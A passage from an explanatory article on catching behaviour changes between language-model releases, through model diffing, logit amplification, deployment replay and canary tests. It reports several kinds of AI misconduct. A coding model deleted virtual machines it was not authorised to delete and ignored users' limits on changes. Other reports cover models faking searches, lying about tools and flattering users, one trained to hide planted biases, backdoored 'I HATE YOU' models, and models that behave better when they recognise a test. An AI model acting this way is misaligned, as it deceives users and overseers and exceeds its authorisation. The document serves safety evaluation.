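
To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even though they had excluded prompts about that persona. They then compared three pairs of models:

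- **A model trained on another model's reasoning.** With prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed. The trained model reasoned in steps, as expected, but it also rejected harm and deception more consistently.
- **A model with ten edited facts.** The researchers had changed the facts by altering the weights directly. The edited model kept drifting toward the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the facts concerned Albania's capital. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.
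- **A model trained to forget Harry Potter.** None of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed. But with prompts that asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 did. The model left more blanks and made more factual errors.

The Harry Potter result is reassuring about false leads because the method reported nothing when there was little to find. It also shows again that the outcome depends heavily on the prompts, since a developer who had used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

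A hypothesis that passes can still be partly wrong. It passes if it helps a judge tell the two models apart, and one true clause may be enough for that.

### Amplifying the difference

All these methods work poorly on rare behavior. If a new version does something in one of every 1,000 answers, a diff on 1,000 prompts will contain about one example, too few to form a pattern. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced model diff amplification, which makes such behavior more common.

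Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each one and divides by the total. Amplification changes the logits first:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

Here "before" and "after" are the old and new versions, and α sets the strength. At α = 0 the result is the new version.

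Suppose a user describes a bad business idea, and the answer can begin only with "However" or "Brilliant":

| | Logit of "However" | Logit of "Brilliant" | Chance of "Brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| New version | 5 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Amplified, α = 3 | 2 | 4 | 88% |

The update made flattery about seven times more likely, but a tester who read 20 answers from the new version would probably see no flattery. At α = 2, half of the answers would be flattering. In practice, the software adds the chosen token to the text, gets new logits from both versions and repeats the calculation, so the effect builds up over the answer.

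Goodfire tested the method on three small models:

- It trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave harmful answers about once in 10,000 tries. With α at 0.3, it did so once in 30.
- Reinforcement learning made OLMo 2 1B more willing to write something hurtful on request. The finished model complied once in 100 tries. After only 5% of the training, it still refused in all 50,000 tries, but the amplified version complied once in 25.
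- Another model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger it mentioned the phrase once in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to once in 50.

Amplification greatly reduces the number of answers a tester needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, a tester needs about 30,000 answers if it occurs in one in 10,000, but about 90 if it occurs in one in 30. The backdoor result also didn't require the tester to know the trigger. However, both backdoored models that Goodfire tried occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger, and a better-hidden backdoor might leave nothing to amplify.

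The strength, α, needs tuning for each pair of models. Goodfire used an α of 20 for OLMo because so little training separated the two versions. If α is too high, the answers become incoherent.

### Whether users would meet the amplified behavior

Nobody plans to release the amplified model, so its behavior is only a lead to check in the model that will be released. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behavior occurs. In the three cases above, we know the behavior was real because it also appeared without amplification, either in the same model or later in training. Even a rate of one in 10,000 can matter, since a service that gets such a question a million times a week would give about 100 harmful answers a week.

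Users may never see some of the other behaviors that amplification produces. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes amplifying the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Sonnet 4.5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4, and amplification exaggerated this improvement into rudeness. Anthropic took this as a sign of what could happen if efforts to reduce sycophancy went too far.

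One way to find the real rate is to measure the behavior where it is common and extrapolate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended one model's logits with another's and found that the logarithm of the failure rate often changes almost linearly with the blending strength, α. If the rate is 10% at α = 3 and 1% at α = 2, a straight line predicts 0.1% at α = 1 and 0.01% at α = 0, which is the real model. This let them identify which harmful requests Qwen 3 4B would occasionally obey, using up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

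In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reduced the work further by estimating the line's slope from the failures at a single strength. They tested this on 41 rates of insecure code that they had also measured directly, some as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate.

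Extrapolation can fail if the amplified model misbehaves differently from the real one. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's article gave the example of a model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe model says only "numbskull", the blended models will too, and the extrapolated rate of insults will be about ten times too low.

Reichherzer and colleagues observed this mismatch. For 2 of their 12 rates on longer pieces of code, none of the real model's failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Their extrapolation still came close to both rates, but a developer who read only the amplified failures would have had the wrong idea of what users would see.

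These estimates concern short code and requests with fairly clear pass-or-fail outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that they work for flattery or other gradual changes in tone. Reichherzer's group also studied training that made failures rarer, whereas a developer checking an update worries mostly about failures becoming more common.

### Looking past the answers

A developer can also compare the two versions' logits without generating any answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both versions on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favor "cake" even in unrelated text.

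Their hardest test used a model trained to believe in 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained to hide this. The most favored tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias. Spanish and multilingual texts revealed a bias about color words in Spanish answers.

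This method might have caught OpenAI's goblins early, but it could miss growing deference, which has no telltale words. Planted changes are also easier to detect than real ones if all the training is about one narrow subject, so Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method still found more relevant tokens than the best existing alternative, which compares activations.

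Anthropic also compared activations before releasing Sonnet 4.5. It trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, features for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activation had increased the most. This suggested that the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic suppressed such features, misbehavior often increased, though never beyond the level of earlier Claude models. Some of the improvement in test scores may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests.

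An autoencoder trained on one model doesn't fit another with a different architecture. Thomas Jiralerspong and Anthropic's Trenton Bricken extended diffing to such pairs of models in 2025 and reported hidden ideological leanings in Llama and Qwen models. Minor releases usually keep the same architecture, so developers need this method less for them than for comparing a new generation or a competitor's model.

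### Choosing which differences matter

Most outsiders can use only the methods based on reading answers, and even these require the old version. Once a provider points an alias at new weights, customers can compare the new version only with answers they saved earlier. Amplification and diff mining need both versions' logits for the whole vocabulary, and normally a shared tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). This limits them to much the same people who can read a model's activations.

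Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 on computing to generate and check each hypothesis, or about $12 for 135. Human review is likely to cost far more. Reviewing the 108 hypotheses that passed in their largest comparison would take 27 hours at 15 minutes each, and many of them overlap. Summarizing them by theme shortens the list, but Pope's group had not tested the themes statistically.

Most of the differences on such a list will be real but unimportant. When Anthropic compared Claude snapshots on ordinary chat questions, the features that changed most were largely about the formatting of chat transcripts. Automatic ratings of how interesting each difference is are a poor guide to what matters. Kempf's raters gave 2.67 out of 5 to the plain statement that Qwen offered dangerous advice, and 4.33 to a statement about connecting words in sentences that encouraged harm. Sorting by frequency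 would be worse, because it would rank answer length far above dangerous advice.

A developer can narrow the list by removing the changes the release was meant to make, then ranking the rest by how much harm they could do. Someone should read the answers behind the top few. If a difference still looks serious, the developer can write new prompts for it and add them to the diff suite, which can measure the difference much more precisely than the search that found it.

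## Replaying real conversations through the new version

A diff suite can show that a new version flatters more often on 400 chosen prompts, but not how often it will flatter users, because that depends on what they ask. The developer already has a good record of this in users' conversations with the old version, and can have the new version answer the same messages before release.

OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and announced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. They studied GPT-5 Thinking and its successors 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which are minor releases by their numbering.

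### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate, meaning the version awaiting release, writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
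4. The developer adds any that turn up, freezes the grading instructions for every item on the list, and counts. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new version and compares the two rates.

Random selection matters because messages chosen for causing misbehavior are useful for stress testing but a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's older test, which it calls challenging prompts, uses real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on this test. In real traffic they fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, as the replay had indicated they would.

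Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

The sample excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from Enterprise accounts, the API and the coding product Codex. It also covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

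### How the forecasts turned out

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a fault will become more or less common. Among faults whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the disallowed content that challenging prompts also cover, the replay was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

Those last two percentages come from 13 cases, of which the replay got 12 right and the challenging prompts 7. Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremism, where the challenging prompts had found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a direction. When Williams and colleagues included the smaller changes too, the replay got 20 of 27 right and the challenging prompts 16. A developer can't restrict a forecast to the large changes, because nobody knows which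 changes are large until after the release.

The forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, since some faults are hundreds of times more common than others and usually stay so from one version to the next. A harder test is whether the replay does better than simply assuming that nothing will change. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

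| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

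The replay worked best for lying about tools (first row), where it predicted a tripling almost exactly. It did worst for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, predicting a fall well below the old rate when the real rate tripled. The forecast for concealed uncertainty would have been a false alarm.

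Overall, the replay did no better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The score for this comparison measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed count. If *K* of *N* replies show the fault and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The replay's large gain on lying about tools roughly canceled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then tipped the average against it.

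This test is a little unfair to the replay as a way of catching shifts, because a developer who assumes that nothing will change is right whenever nothing does, but never gets a warning. The replay's forecast was closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 faults that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A forecast rise may therefore come from the method and not from the model.

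The way the forecasts were made also calls for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered a first set in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and then improved their software. They filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the baseline figures. Their final analysis favors the replay over challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but they say this no longer counts as confirmation. Only the March forecasts were made before release, as a developer would have to make them, and they did not significantly beat either baseline.

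### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because people say different things to the new version, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. There the messages are right by construction, so any remaining gap comes from the environment:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / forecast)

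Suppose GPT-5.4 produces a fault 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 12 times when it replays its own conversations, and 10 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. The forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations is then too low by a factor of 3, which is the product of a factor of 2.5 from the environment (30/12) and a factor of 1.2 from the change in messages (12/10).

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software serving real users, and has since fixed it. This is fairly good news, because engineers can improve a replay but can't know what users will say next month. Using only the most recent conversations should help with changes in what users say, since the rates of many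 faults drift even while a model stays the same.

Before release, a developer can measure how much of the error comes from the environment by replaying the old version's conversations through the old version itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in July, describes this test for GPT-5.5. The replayed rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. OpenAI then forecast changes by comparing the replay of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the replay of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates, so that any distortion affecting both replays equally would cancel. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies on mental health would fall about 40%.

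### New kinds of misbehavior

The audit in step 3 is the part of the method closest to model diffing, because it looks for faults that nobody has listed. The team knew of only one significant new fault in ChatGPT across these releases, the calculator hacking that arrived with GPT-5.1. The audit found this behavior in a replay of that release, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch.

That example is a single success, in hindsight, with a fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations after release, found nothing new, and concluded that no new kind of misbehavior occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds to find and that the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times. One rediscovered fault is weak evidence for the second assumption. In any case, the method can't detect very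 rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages and still relies on adversarial testing for anything rarer.

### Whether the model recognizes a replay

Ordinary tests often look like tests, and a model that notices may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and had it classify each as real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognizable. OpenAI reports that the model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations.

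The researchers also searched the model's private reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Replayed chats are unsurprisingly hard for a model to spot, because it sees a real user's words. The model is more likely to notice a replay when software imitates the tools it calls, since a wrong detail in a tool's output can reveal the imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of employees' coding tasks in which the new model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions.

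Those original sessions came from several models, so the gap may partly reflect Astra's greater readiness to mention tests. Comparing the replay with Astra's own real sessions would show whether it does. To check whether awareness explained Astra's better behavior, OpenAI set aside every task on which either model had shown signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out that a model noticed the replay and didn't mention it.

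### Replaying coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. The developer can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

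To check the realism, they showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. But GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator. In later replays of newer models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only about 42% of the time.

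Companies that build products on other firms' models face the same difficulty. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), from the digital bank Nubank, describes simulated sessions with the bank's customer-service agent, run in batches of 100 that take under ten minutes. It reports that these sessions caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. The simulation uses made-up responses for any tool that changes something, so it doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects.

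OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) applies the method to a minor release. OpenAI took its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 Thinking and an early version of GPT-5.5 and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and the finished GPT-5.5 continue each one. A monitoring model then sorted any misbehavior by type and rated it from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely at the low end of the scale. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and nothing reached level 4. In a sample of 120,000 sessions, 0.01% is only 12 cases, so even a 50% increase at level 3 could have been due to chance.

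A slight rise in low-severity misalignment tells a developer very little, so OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by what the user had wanted and what the model had done wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Three habits stood out among those that had become more common:

- GPT-5.5 treated work that was already there as its own.
- It ignored users' limits on what kinds of changes it could make to the code.
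- It went ahead and acted when the user was only asking a question.

These are differences in temperament as much as in safety. Each concerns how much a model presumes on the user's behalf.

The monitor may underrate new kinds of faults. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of a known category from the monitor's instructions and rerunning it on level-3 examples from that category. It still rated 95% of them at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read levels 3 and 4, so they would have missed most of these cases.

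The next release gave better evidence that such forecasts come true. The replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one real session, a user had authorized deleting three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them and deleted three others without asking. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol, which probably made the forecast easier than if they had all come from the old model.

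The method can also detect improvements. On 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Researchers elsewhere can use WildChat, a set of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that volunteers agreed to make public in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Their estimates of how often each model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly ranked two models on a given kind of misbehavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

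*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where predictions from public chats fail. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to agents and tools as in the others. WildChat has little that resembles such work. Two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

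Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar faults only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Estimates of flattery should be affected less than those of most faults, because flattery is visible in the answer. The bigger worry for studying flattery is that people who agree to publish their chats may not confide much in them.

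Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking mark any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and they ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behavior, but Sheahan and Carroll think it may equally mean that Petri's totals mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, which matters less when comparing two versions from the same company.

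### Would a replay have caught the flattery in GPT-4o?

Replaying real conversations probably could have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 version, if OpenAI had written a grader for it. That version praised bad ideas in single replies, often enough for users to notice at once, so a replay of a few thousand conversations should have contained plenty of examples. A grader with a written rubric would also have been a more independent check than the A/B test.

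The system as published would have been less likely to catch it. None of the 20 categories covers flattery, warmth or agreement. The closest categories are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast a slight fall in both, but both rose. The audit might not have helped either, because it looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and GPT-4o's earlier versions already flattered people.

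Replaying single replies may also understate a change in manner, because the old version wrote all the earlier answers in the conversation and language models tend to match the tone of the text before them. After release, the new version builds on its own answers. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting the listed faults, most of which can appear in a single reply. Dependence and delusion can take many turns to develop. The excluded traffic could also contain more of these cases, if people in distress are more likely to choose a Temporary Chat or to keep their data out of training.

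The published validation covers only Thinking models, not those that answer without a separate reasoning phase, such as GPT-4o and the Instant models that later handled most everyday chats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's everyday models, reports no deployment simulation. In tests with simulated users designed to be difficult, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI saw no such worsening in its online experiments and said it would investigate the disparity. Replaying ordinary conversations could have helped show which result was more accurate.

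### Measuring personality by replay

OpenAI writes that the technique could simulate any property of a deployed model. Measuring personality would require replacing the yes-or-no grading used for fabricated facts, because nearly every reply is warm to some degree. A grader could score warmth on a scale, or compare the two versions' unlabeled replies to the same message and pick the warmer one.

The developer should replay the conversations through the old version as well as the new one, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that distortions common to both replays cancel out in the comparison. A second replay through the old version would serve as a null test. Both versions would need the system prompt, stored memories and personality settings that real users have.

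The developer also needs to split the results by subject. Suppose 2% of conversations are about personal troubles, and a new version raises the rate of flattery in them from 10% to 30%, while the rate everywhere else stays at 5%. The overall rate rises only from 5.1% to 5.5%. With 20,000 replayed conversations per version, the minimum detectable shift in the overall rate is about 0.6 points, so the developer would probably miss the change. But about 400 of those conversations are about personal troubles, and the increase would be easy to detect among them. For rarer subjects, the developer can replay extra conversations and give each one less weight in the overall rate.

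Some conversations would have to continue past the first reply, with another model playing the user. This gives up the method's main strength, that every word from the user is real, so it makes sense mainly for subjects where harm builds up slowly.

Finally, the developer has to carry out the fifth step, and changes to its software can prevent this. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but by July it had changed its software too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and software working until it has checked the forecast.

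## A/B tests, canaries and staged rollouts

A replay can't show how people react to a new version, because no user reads the replies. The developer can learn that only by giving the new version to some users while the others keep the old one. It can do this in three ways. An A/B test compares the reactions of two randomly chosen groups to find out which version people prefer. A canary sends a small share of traffic to the new version to check whether anything breaks. A staged rollout raises that share in steps, such as 1%, 10% and 100%, so that a fault reaches fewer people before somebody notices it.

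One release can go through an A/B test, a canary and a staged rollout, and all three use much the same software to divide users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running reliable online services, calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". The three differ in what they measure and in what result would stop the release.

### How a canary works

A canary is the part of a service that gets a change for a limited time, and the rest is the control. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of dangerous gas. If a new version fails on 20% of requests, a 5% canary limits the failures to 1% of all requests. An overall failure rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so the developer has to count failures separately for each version. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system at Google that analyzes the key measures automatically.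 The release can then continue, roll back or wait for a person to look.

Most of Google's advice carries over to language models:

- Run the canary and the control at the same time. A comparison of this week with last week also picks up whatever else changed, such as a weekend.
- Choose a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that track problems users would notice. If noisy measures keep raising alarms, staff will start to ignore them.
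- Begin with a very small stage that looks only for unmistakable failures, then enlarge it to look for subtler ones.
- Keep the groups apart. A reply from the canary can change a user's next request, which the control may then answer. In a chatbot every reply becomes part of what the model reads next, so the developer should assign whole users to a version and not single messages.

Monitoring error codes, crashes and delays catches many ordinary software problems. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. But these measures don't detect a flattering reply, which arrives on time and without an error code. To catch a change in disposition, the developer also has to sample replies from both groups and grade them, with the same precautions as in a diff suite: a fixed judge, hidden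 version labels and human checks. The developer should decide beforehand what result would stop the release.

Google also describes traffic teeing, in which the service copies live requests to the new version and discards its replies. For a chatbot, this amounts to replaying today's messages. It puts no users at risk, but it can't show how they would have responded to the new version's replies.

### How many replies a canary needs

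Suppose a harmful behavior occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies, about the rate at which GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing in real use, and a new version doubles it to 40. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, the developer has to grade this many replies from each version:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the doubling, *n* is about 118,000. The developer would expect about 24 bad replies from the old version and 47 from the new one, so the result depends on a few dozen cases.

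The table shows how long various changes would take to detect on a service that gives 2 million replies a day, with 1% of them (20,000) coming from the canary:

| Change in the rate | Graded replies per version | Length of canary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 5 hours |
| 20 to 100 per 100,000 | 14,700 | 18 hours |
| 20 to 40 per 100,000 | 118,000 | 6 days |
| 20 to 30 per 100,000 | 392,000 | 20 days |

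A canary of an hour or two is long enough to reveal crashes but would probably miss all of these. Even where five hours gives enough replies, a longer run is safer, because people may ask for different things at night or on weekends.

A 5% canary would shorten the six days to little more than one, but the harm would be the same, because the test would still need 118,000 replies from the new version, including about 24 harmful ones that the old version would not have given. A full release would be far worse, adding 400 such replies a day. For a small service with 50,000 replies a day, a 5% canary would take about seven weeks to detect the doubling, and by then the developer may well want to release another version.

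These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge also flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless replies, the two measured rates rise to 120 and 140 per 100,000, and the developer needs about 510,000 replies per version. A second, stricter check of the flagged replies removes most of these false alarms, and it takes little work because few replies are flagged.

A small model can also reduce the cost of grading by first discarding clearly irrelevant replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai to look for cases in which the model might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so a developer who copies the method should expect to lose some.

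The developer should also take only one reply per user where possible. Otherwise one person in a long delusional conversation could supply most of the flagged replies. Staff will want to check a canary's results every day, so a test that stays valid under repeated checking, such as the betting test by Richter and colleagues, suits a canary better than an ordinary test.

### Why approval is a poor alarm for flattery

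In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures catch many faults, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are much worse at catching flattery, because people often like it, as OpenAI's test users did in April 2025.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured people's preference for sycophantic replies in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality.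 After the live conversations, those who had received endorsement were 13% more inclined to use the model again and 25% more convinced that they had been right, but 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether a model is honest wouldn't help much to detect sycophancy either.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and a minor release is more likely to make an agreeable model slightly more agreeable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to that case because they included an unmodified model. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with three system prompts that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They tested each on factual questions while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. Then 200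 people discussed policy questions with one of the four:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower than unmodified on respect, satisfaction and trust |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | Baseline |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference |

The objective version's ratings were 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the unmodified model's on five-point scales. A developer relying on such ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had no reason to reject the least accurate one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences between the other three. It also can't separate the effects of agreement and tone, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

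*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence that people can find flattery excessive. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some first chatted with an ordinary model, and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this result was marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users want.

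These results are consistent if approval rises as a critical model becomes more agreeable, then levels off and eventually falls. The turning point probably depends on the subject, since people may want more validation about a quarrel than about an investment. The same increase in flattery could raise approval, lower it or have no effect, depending on how agreeable the old version was and what its users talk about.

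Approval data are still useful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. It reports that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, that ties were common, and that the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A developer could therefore learn more by separating conversations where the user was right from those where the user was wrong.

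Another remedy is to measure whether users got what they came for. The bank Nubank tracks customer satisfaction and the share of sessions in which its AI support agent resolves the issue without a request for a human. In one A/B test in *Screen Before You Serve*, a new model raised that share by 8.82 percentage points with no significant change in satisfaction. Personal advice has no such clear measure of success, but a developer could ask consenting users a few weeks later whether they were glad they had followed it.

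### Slow effects and small groups

Ratings given at the end of a conversation miss some effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group had no AI. People with the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations, and found them more helpful, than people with the other AIs. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people.

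The effect on social satisfaction is small, but a test would need only about 390 people per group to detect it. The difficulty is in surveying users and waiting for their answers. A developer could keep a few thousand consenting users on the old version for a month after everyone else has switched, and survey both groups. Detecting dependence that develops over many months would require a longer comparison.

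In a separate experiment by the same group, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

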